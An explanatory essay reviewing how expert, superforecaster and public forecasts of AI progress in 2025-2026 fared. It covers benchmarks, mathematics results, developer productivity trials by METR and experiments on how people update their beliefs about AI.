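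The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and a new model soon matched even the 33% forecast for 2030. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. These percentages are imprecise because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of FRI's post pointed out, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. The standard error on a score of 33% is about 12 percentage points. Luck could therefore explain much of the gap between 14% and 33%, but is unlikely to explain a score of 53%.

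Progress also outpaced several other forecasts. Before the panel's spring survey closed, one model had come close to its forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Most panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

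One question had an awkward twist, because it asked when AI would outdo the forecasters themselves. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of a group of superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median dates for AI to beat that group as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July 2026 several systems had probably drawn level, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Drawing level is not yet winning, so the superforecasters' date may turn out to be only a little late. Many panelists doubted that a win would mean much. The benchmark includes many questions about weather, sports and financial data, on which easy access to data helps more than judgment, and with new systems entering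 every two weeks one may pass the mark by chance. (Good Judgment, which stresses these doubts, sells superforecasters' work.)

Counting the forecasts that AI has already overtaken exaggerates the panel's pessimism. The forecast of 33% by 2030 proved too low in 2025, but if it had been too high, nobody could have shown that until 2030 was over. Early results on long-range questions therefore come almost entirely from cases where AI moved faster than expected. Some of the panel's open forecasts may still prove too high, possibly including Todd's own median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026.

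That bias can't explain everything. It applies much less to questions that close soon, at the end of 2026, and forecasts for that date have fallen on FrontierMath, programming, time horizons and revenue.

### Mathematics

Forecasters missed by the widest margin in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on a December 2024 survey, reported a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, and the maintainers of Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

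Converting the 28-year error to a probability lets us compare it with the other results. If a researcher thought the chance was the same every year, with a 50% chance of a solution within 30 years, the chance of one within the first 21 months would be about 4%. That puts the Navier–Stokes result between the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad. It was a big surprise, though not an impossible one, and a researcher who expected progress to start slowly would have given it a probability below 4%.

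LEAP's experts were closer, with a median forecast in 2025 of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a prize problem by 2040, as Tetlock and Karger report. That forecast has no score yet, because the Clay Mathematics Institute must first recognize a solution. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and calls that "woefully off", though the Institute may not recognize a solution by then, which would put the 7% on the right side. Todd had expected a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, and that reasoning has certainly failed.

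Shortly before the breakthroughs, a cautious forecast about AI and mathematics still did well. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked how many problems on a list of unsolved ones AI would have solved by May 1, 2026. The 118 forecasters gave a probability of about 63% to one or none, which was correct, 29.3% to two, and 8.1% to more than two. Someone grading such forecasts that May could have concluded that the cautious forecasters understood the field well, but by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems that were more important than those on the list.

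### Why some forecasts were about right and others far too slow

FrontierMath appears in both records, so its forecasts can help explain why the records differ. The median respondent in the AI Digest survey expected a score of 40% at the end of 2025. Todd, who was more bullish than most LEAP panelists, expected 32% at the end of 2026, despite answering more than half a year after the survey had closed. The later target date can't explain the lower forecast, so much of the difference must come from who answered and how. The AI Digest respondents had sought out a survey on AI progress, and half of them already expected human-level machines by 2030. Todd describes the LEAP forecasts as rushed and admits to having misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may well double again from 10% to 20%, but Todd had in effect expected it to gain the same two points and reach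 about 12%.

The length of a forecast can also affect how accurate it looks, because errors in a growth rate compound. If revenue grows 4.8-fold a year and a forecaster expects it to triple each year, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and by a factor of about 4 after three.

Some years are also easier to forecast than others. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then stayed on the new one. Forecasting this way would not have hurt his accuracy in a steadier period. AI researchers don't always underestimate progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 352 researchers' 2016 predictions for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing high school essays, and concluded that as a group they had got the pace "just right". Their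 predictions did well over the following six or seven years, although researchers surveyed in 2024 did badly on mathematics within two.

Forecast errors also depend on the kind of question. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. The 2025 survey partly repeats this pattern, with forecasts too low for the Cybench benchmark and too high for public concern. AI companies' revenue doesn't fit the pattern, because it is a real-world measure and even respondents who expected rapid progress guessed barely half of the actual figure.

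In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what AI would manage by the end of the year in five areas, naming one task in each with about an 80% chance and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades these forecasts as of August 13. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of forecast. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it was doubtful whether AI could write up such results well enough for a leading journal. Playing and designing games were a little ahead, while making videos and organizing events were roughly on track. AI was far from able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody had clearly documented it organizing a child's birthday party.

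If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two of the easier tasks, probably completed a third, and completed one of the harder ones "in spirit". That is close to the total expected for the whole year. Cotra estimates that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but warns that tasks which are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

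Forecasts about the wider economy have held up best. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and as of October 2026 Todd agrees that there has been none. In early 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The success of these forecasts is little help in choosing between views of AI's future, because people who expected human-level AI by 2030 mostly made the same prediction as people who expected it decades later.

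### Who forecasts best

After grading forecasts of the past 18 months, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The AI questions in the 2022 tournament support ranking experts above superforecasters. The experts gave the four results probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and multiply these ratios, the combined ratio is about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor.

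Multiplying is valid only if the four results are independent, and they plainly aren't. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and the same advances helped at the Olympiad. A forecaster who underestimated one was likely to underestimate all four. When every pair of questions has a correlation of r, a common formula for how many independent questions n of them are worth is

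effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the four results provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. Scaling down the evidence in proportion reduces the ratio from 65:1 to about 5:1. Adding more benchmarks would barely help, since even a thousand with that correlation would provide less evidence than two independent questions. A ratio of 5:1 is still a reason to prefer the experts on near-term AI benchmarks, but it is too weak to justify preferring them on AGI, and the results on climate questions are evidence against the experts.

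When experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually predict more progress, but LEAP also includes exceptions. Compared with the experts, the superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon sooner, and to beat superforecasters at forecasting sooner.

Even when questions are independent, small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose one group's true average Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the gap between them on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap reaches two standard errors only after 400 questions, and the tournament has resolved 38. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus led a team of ten AI systems by 0.26 points per question. That lead was so small relative to the variation between questions that two equally skilled teams would differ by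 at least as much about 94% of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points, which was statistically significant. Questions can therefore reveal large differences in skill, but most differences between groups of human forecasters are small.

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored 0.059 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them by 2030 scored −0.014 (higher is better). That difference is negligible, since individual totals on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. AI Futures Project suggests that because the group was about right on benchmarks, its median date of 2030 is naively on track. But respondents with later dates did just as well on the same benchmarks, so the results support the later dates too. A person can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades if they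 think benchmarks leave out most of what human workers do.

Some individuals have now done well more than once. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI 2027 scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, came 41st of 413. Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues finished in the top 16. They gained most on Cybench and public concern, and lost most by overestimating results on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified. These rankings cover only staff who agreed to be named, which probably makes the organization's forecasts look better than they were.

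In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on the long-term risks facing humanity were all close to zero, so accuracy on near-term questions gave little indication of whose long-term views were more credible. The next large group of questions from that tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

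## Experiments on what people conclude from evidence about AI

Forecasters who underestimated AI may have lacked good evidence, or they may have had it and given it too little weight. Their records don't show which is true, because nobody controlled what each forecaster had seen. Researchers can control this in an experiment by giving randomly chosen people some information, an argument or a session with an AI system, then comparing their beliefs with those of people who received something else. In most such experiments, researchers have asked participants about jobs, policy and risk, and in very few have they asked how capable AI will become.

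### Forecasts and expert estimates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to teachers, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

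Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for the policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), even though one date was two years away and another was 36. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because participants found it more credible. This result alone does not show that the 2060 date had a larger effect than the others, since one group can pass the threshold for significance and another just miss it when the two hardly differ.

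Credibility also affects how to interpret the lack of change. If someone thinks experts would make dramatic predictions whether or not they were true, it is reasonable for that person to ignore such a prediction, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The participants who were unmoved by the 2026 date were right about jobs, since AI has had no large effect on employment so far.

In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) measured more precisely how far people revise their estimates. They asked full-time employees in the United States and Japan what share of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. The median answers were 10%, 20% and 30%. They then told one random group that a well-known study put the share at 14%, told another that it was 47%, and asked again. Their analysis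 covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese, surveyed in May and June 2024.

A simple way to describe the response is

change in belief = w × (expert figure − old belief)

where w is the weight a person gives to the expert figure. A weight of 1 means adopting the figure and 0 means ignoring it. For the ten-year question the average weight was about 0.07 in the United States and 0.11 in Japan. For the one-year question it was 0.02 and 0.03. (The paper's prose makes these effects a hundred times larger, apparently through a slip with percentage points.) The two groups saw figures 33 points apart, so these weights imply that their ten-year forecasts ended up only about two points further apart in the United States and four in Japan.

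On the ten-year question, 46% of American and 59% of Japanese respondents kept their first answer. Americans who were confident in that answer gave the new figure a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for other Americans. Under Bayes' rule, people should change a firmly held belief less, so this difference is expected, but the difference doesn't show that their confidence was justified.

The small response was not clearly a mistake, because the evidence was poor. Aoki and colleagues did not cite a source or say when the jobs would be replaced, so a respondent could accept that AI would eventually replace 47% of jobs without changing a ten-year forecast. The original studies had also estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, which is a weaker claim than replacement, and the 47% came from a 2017 paper on computerization in general.

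Political messages had somewhat larger effects, though on policy views. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view, though some may have been repeating what they had just read. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but about 3% did.

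### Arguments for experts and for an audience

A good argument might change experts' beliefs about AI, even if the public is not swayed by a number. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, on the fear that advanced systems will not share human goals. Another was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI, and a third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, served as a baseline. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements on a five-point scale, including one that AGI is too far away to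 worry about.

The answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the four passages had similar effects. Field sees this as a sign that people's worldviews resist new arguments, but the sample is too small to establish that. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average changes for two passages would have to differ by almost half a point to be statistically significant, which is a large difference to expect from five minutes' reading.

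Field also found that people who knew less of the vocabulary of AI safety research worried less about catastrophe, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism. The correlation was weak, and the causation could be reversed, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Some participants were clearly skeptical for other reasons. One complained that the reading tried to "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", an objection that adding another point to the graph wouldn't answer.

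*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what looks like a much larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

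The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both surveys did not change their answer. The median exaggerates the shift because participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis replaced each range with its midpoint. If a few people move up a range, the median can therefore jump by 20 points.

The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

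| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing at all.)

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the shift the arguments caused. Kestin and Soares could have given the same two surveys to people who heard a talk on another subject in between. Any change in that group would have come from answering twice or from having an hour to think. A second group could have heard a speaker argue the opposite, which would help separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to agree with the speaker. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces social pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood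 ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of a real shift, based on comparing the observed split, 29 people up and 6 down, with a coin toss. This rules out chance as the explanation but doesn't favor any particular cause.

The attendees had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered the first survey but not the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the data from the 89 who answered both would overstate the effect. The result may hold for curious newcomers at similar events, but it is weak evidence about people who would never attend one.

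### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who use AI every day at work have first-hand evidence about it that no speaker can offer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, which tested how well people interpret that evidence. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

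Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts who had read a detailed description of the trial predicted even larger savings, with the 34 economists predicting 39% and the 54 machine learning experts 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they misjudged the difference that AI made. That difference is harder to judge because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never learns how long the other way would have taken. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting,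 checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. But newer models don't make it easier for people to judge how much AI speeds them up. The developers misjudged this by about 39 percentage points for work they had just done themselves, and people using faster tools still can't see how long the same task would have taken without them.

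### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but METR considers the results unreliable because too many developers were no longer willing to work without AI.

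Some developers declined to take part in METR's study. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

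Holding back a modest share of tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose the held-back tasks make up a fifth of a developer's working time, and AI would halve the time they take and save 4% of the time on the rest. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but the true saving would be about 13%. METR therefore considers its estimates a probable lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favor a large one, compared with 6% overall. The participant who wrote about the 2025 trial had also held back important or daunting tasks, so the slowdown measured in that trial may be somewhat overstated too.

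This selection is a particular problem because it depends on the belief being tested. The more firmly developers believe AI helps them, the less likely they are to join a trial that could show whether they are right. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but they rely on respondents' perceptions, which can be wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On questions about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some low-value work very quick. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project barely needed one. Looking back,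 the median respondent thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group.

People who used AI more, and those who used the programming agents Claude Code or Codex, reported larger gains. This is the nearest thing to evidence on whether users of stronger systems judge AI differently, but it has at least two explanations. Stronger tools may help more, or people who already think highly of AI may be quicker to adopt them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, which makes it harder to tell why the reported gains differed.

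METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or done different work. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the increase.

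### What people learn from using AI

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how much time people expected AI to save with how much it saved, in three studies with 2,691 participants. The tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists, took less than five minutes. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them with or without a chatbot. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. The predictions for work without AI were quite accurate, but people using AI needed 86 seconds instead of the predicted 43. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were ten seconds slower than people without it.

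In the last of the three studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to do two tasks with AI and the other half to do them alone. All participants then chose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. So a little experience with AI made their judgment worse. The study covered only one session, and people might learn better over months. The time spent typing a prompt also matters much less when an AI agent then does a day's work.

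People can overestimate how much AI helps them even when it does help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised scores by about 3 points on the scale of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but participants overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

Using AI also changes what people feel about it. In July 2023, for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, assessing two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. They had predicted that people who saw AI do this kind of work would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology.

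On average, using ChatGPT made no difference to how likely people thought they were to lose their job to a machine or to someone with better technical skills. The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. Most users rated ChatGPT as useful, so disappointment with it probably doesn't explain the result. They seem to have concluded that it would help them, without considering whether an employer could use it instead of them.

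All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them, so the effect on complete newcomers could be larger. The models of 2023 were also far weaker than those of 2026, so Haslberger and colleagues could not test how people respond to watching AI finish a week of their own work. People who see that may think of AI as a replacement, whereas those who only see it improve an email may reasonably think of it as a better tool.

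### The missing experiment

In these studies, people with weakly held views changed them most, both the less confident Americans who saw the job estimates and the newcomers at Harvard. A forecast alone had little effect, perhaps because people couldn't check it. Using AI directly had clearer effects on attitudes, but users were often wrong about what it had just done for them. These patterns are tentative because the studies asked different questions and most measured beliefs only once, minutes after the treatment.

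None of these experiments showed people careful measurements of what AI can do and then asked how capable it would become. The closest is a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, described by Battiston and colleagues, which showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation but not for ordinary redistribution. Vazirani, in *A Demonstration Utilizing OpenAI’s GDPval Benchmark*, proposes letting people look up how well AI performs tasks from their own profession, but would again measure support for policies. Newer experiments also concentrate on economic effects. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 American and British managers videos about productivity or job displacement. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs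 and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with 1,500 planned participants and videos on whether technology replaces or complements workers. They have not yet posted results.

A better test would randomly assign people to see a current model, a model from two years ago or something unrelated to AI. The models would attempt randomly chosen tasks from each person's field, and the researchers would show the failures too, because successes alone would impress people regardless of how capable the model was. Before and after, participants would give probabilities for results due within a year, such as the record time horizon, and for more distant milestones. Comparing the two model groups would show whether seeing a stronger system changes people's expectations, without the results being skewed by enthusiasts choosing the strongest tools.

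Such an experiment would need only about 400 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, assuming that people's changes in probability have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The researchers should ask participants again a month later to see whether the change lasts, and score the one-year forecasts once the outcomes are known. If a group became more confident but its forecasts were no more accurate, it would have learned little from the demonstration.

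## How beliefs changed as new evidence arrived in 2026

Several prominent forecasters changed their timelines more than once in 2026, most sharply in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. There was no control group, so nobody can know what they would have believed without the latest news. Their revisions can still be judged against probability theory, which limits how a rational person's beliefs can move on average.

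### How a rational belief moves

A rational forecaster cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their probability on average. Take again the person who gives acceleration a 20% chance and is waiting to see whether a new model makes a jump. A jump has a 60% chance under acceleration and a 20% chance under steady growth, so its overall chance is 28%. Seeing a jump would raise the probability of acceleration to 43%, and seeing none, which has a 72% chance, would lower it to 11%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 20%, the probability the person started with. A forecaster who expects the evidence to raise the probability on average should raise it now.

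The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*. He argued that many people who worry little about advanced AI while it is abstract would worry much more if they had a very capable system in front of them. If they can foresee this, they should either worry more now or explain why the later worry would be a mistake. The rule also limits how often big changes of mind should happen. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance should think there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever give it 50%, since otherwise their future beliefs would average more than 5%.

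The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). If p is the probability of an event, p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about it, which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster,

expected sum of squared changes in p = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The two sides are equal because the forecaster's next probability, q, must on average equal the current probability, p. The average of (q − p)² and the average fall from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q) then both equal the average of q² minus p².

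Suppose someone's probability that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 goes from 30% to 50%, back to 40% and then up to 70%. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, or 0.14 in total. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a probability p, is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen. A forecaster whose probabilities usually moved this much without a fall in uncertainty would be overreacting to news. Too little movement compared with the fall in uncertainty would suggest underreaction.

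A single series of forecasts can't establish either. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, hears nothing more, and then learns the outcome. Uncertainty falls by 0.09 whether or not the event happens. The squared change in the forecast is 0.81 if the event happens, nine times the fall in uncertainty, and 0.01 if it doesn't, a ninth of the fall. A perfectly rational forecaster would get the first result one time in ten and the second nine times in ten, for an average of 0.09.

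The test also needs probabilities for a fixed event, because the median of a timeline can drift predictably. A forecaster might think that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, is equally likely to arrive in any given year, with even odds within ten years. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still ten years away, so its date moves one year later. If the date stays the same instead, that suggests something has shortened the forecaster's timeline.

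### Panelists who answered twice

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, FRI asked LEAP's panelists where AI's impact would fall on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The table gives the mean expected level among panelists who answered both times.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
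| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same rule applies to a person's expected level as to a probability, so no panelist should have expected their own to rise. But the panelists all lived through the same nine months, and one surprising period can move everyone's expectations in the same direction. Showing that the panel is predictably slow to update would take many such periods.

The panelists had good reason to raise their estimates, since AI had already exceeded several of their forecasts. Superforecasters as a group started lower than the experts and moved about twice as far, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. In 2025 superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade (Level 7) as the most likely outcome. By 2026 they most often chose a technology of the century (Level 8), and the share of experts who favored that level had risen from 38%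 to 53%. The public's small change is harder to interpret, because people may have missed the year's progress or doubted that it would matter by 2040.

Individual forecasts moved less consistently than the averages. Of the repeat participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Some participants may have lowered their forecasts because adoption was slow, and others because they read the scale differently the second time. Differences in reading the scale increase the squared changes without making anyone more certain, so they would appear as excess movement in Augenblick and Rabin's test. FRI could measure this noise by repeating the question after a week with little AI news.

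### Timelines that lengthened and then shortened

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

The forecast dates then moved earlier. The table gives median forecasts for when an AI company would rather dismiss its human engineers than stop using AI for coding, made by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April and by Lifland and colleagues in August.

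| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain only part of the April revision. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years of human work to one year, because Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo then assumed, that change alone moves the forecast earlier by a little over six months. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore affected the forecast twice, as a data point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement. Counting it both ways is justified only if using the model revealed something that its measured time horizon left out.

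In August the group added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the present speed-up, D is the doubling time of u − 1, and automation requires a twentyfold speed-up, the wait is

wait = D × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. That date depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody had measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second programming trial, as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the same doubling time, a speed-up of 1.04 gives a date in the spring of 2030, and a speed-up of 4 gives one in the autumn of 2027. Better evidence about the current speed-up could therefore move the forecast by years, even if everyone agreed on how fast it was growing.

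### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Such evidence arrived on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

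The main published measurement of Anthropic's rate of progress uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

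Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and a company that is catching up can accelerate more than the field as a whole.

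A one-time jump could also have produced the 1.9 figure. If a company makes 12 months of ordinary progress in a year, plus a single jump worth 11 months, it averages 1.9 times its normal pace for that year. If it then returns to its normal pace, the two-year average falls to about 1.5, whereas a lasting change would keep it at 1.9. Results from after the jump are therefore especially useful for telling the two apart, and some came from Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single step at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, but the internal models make that account much harder to defend.

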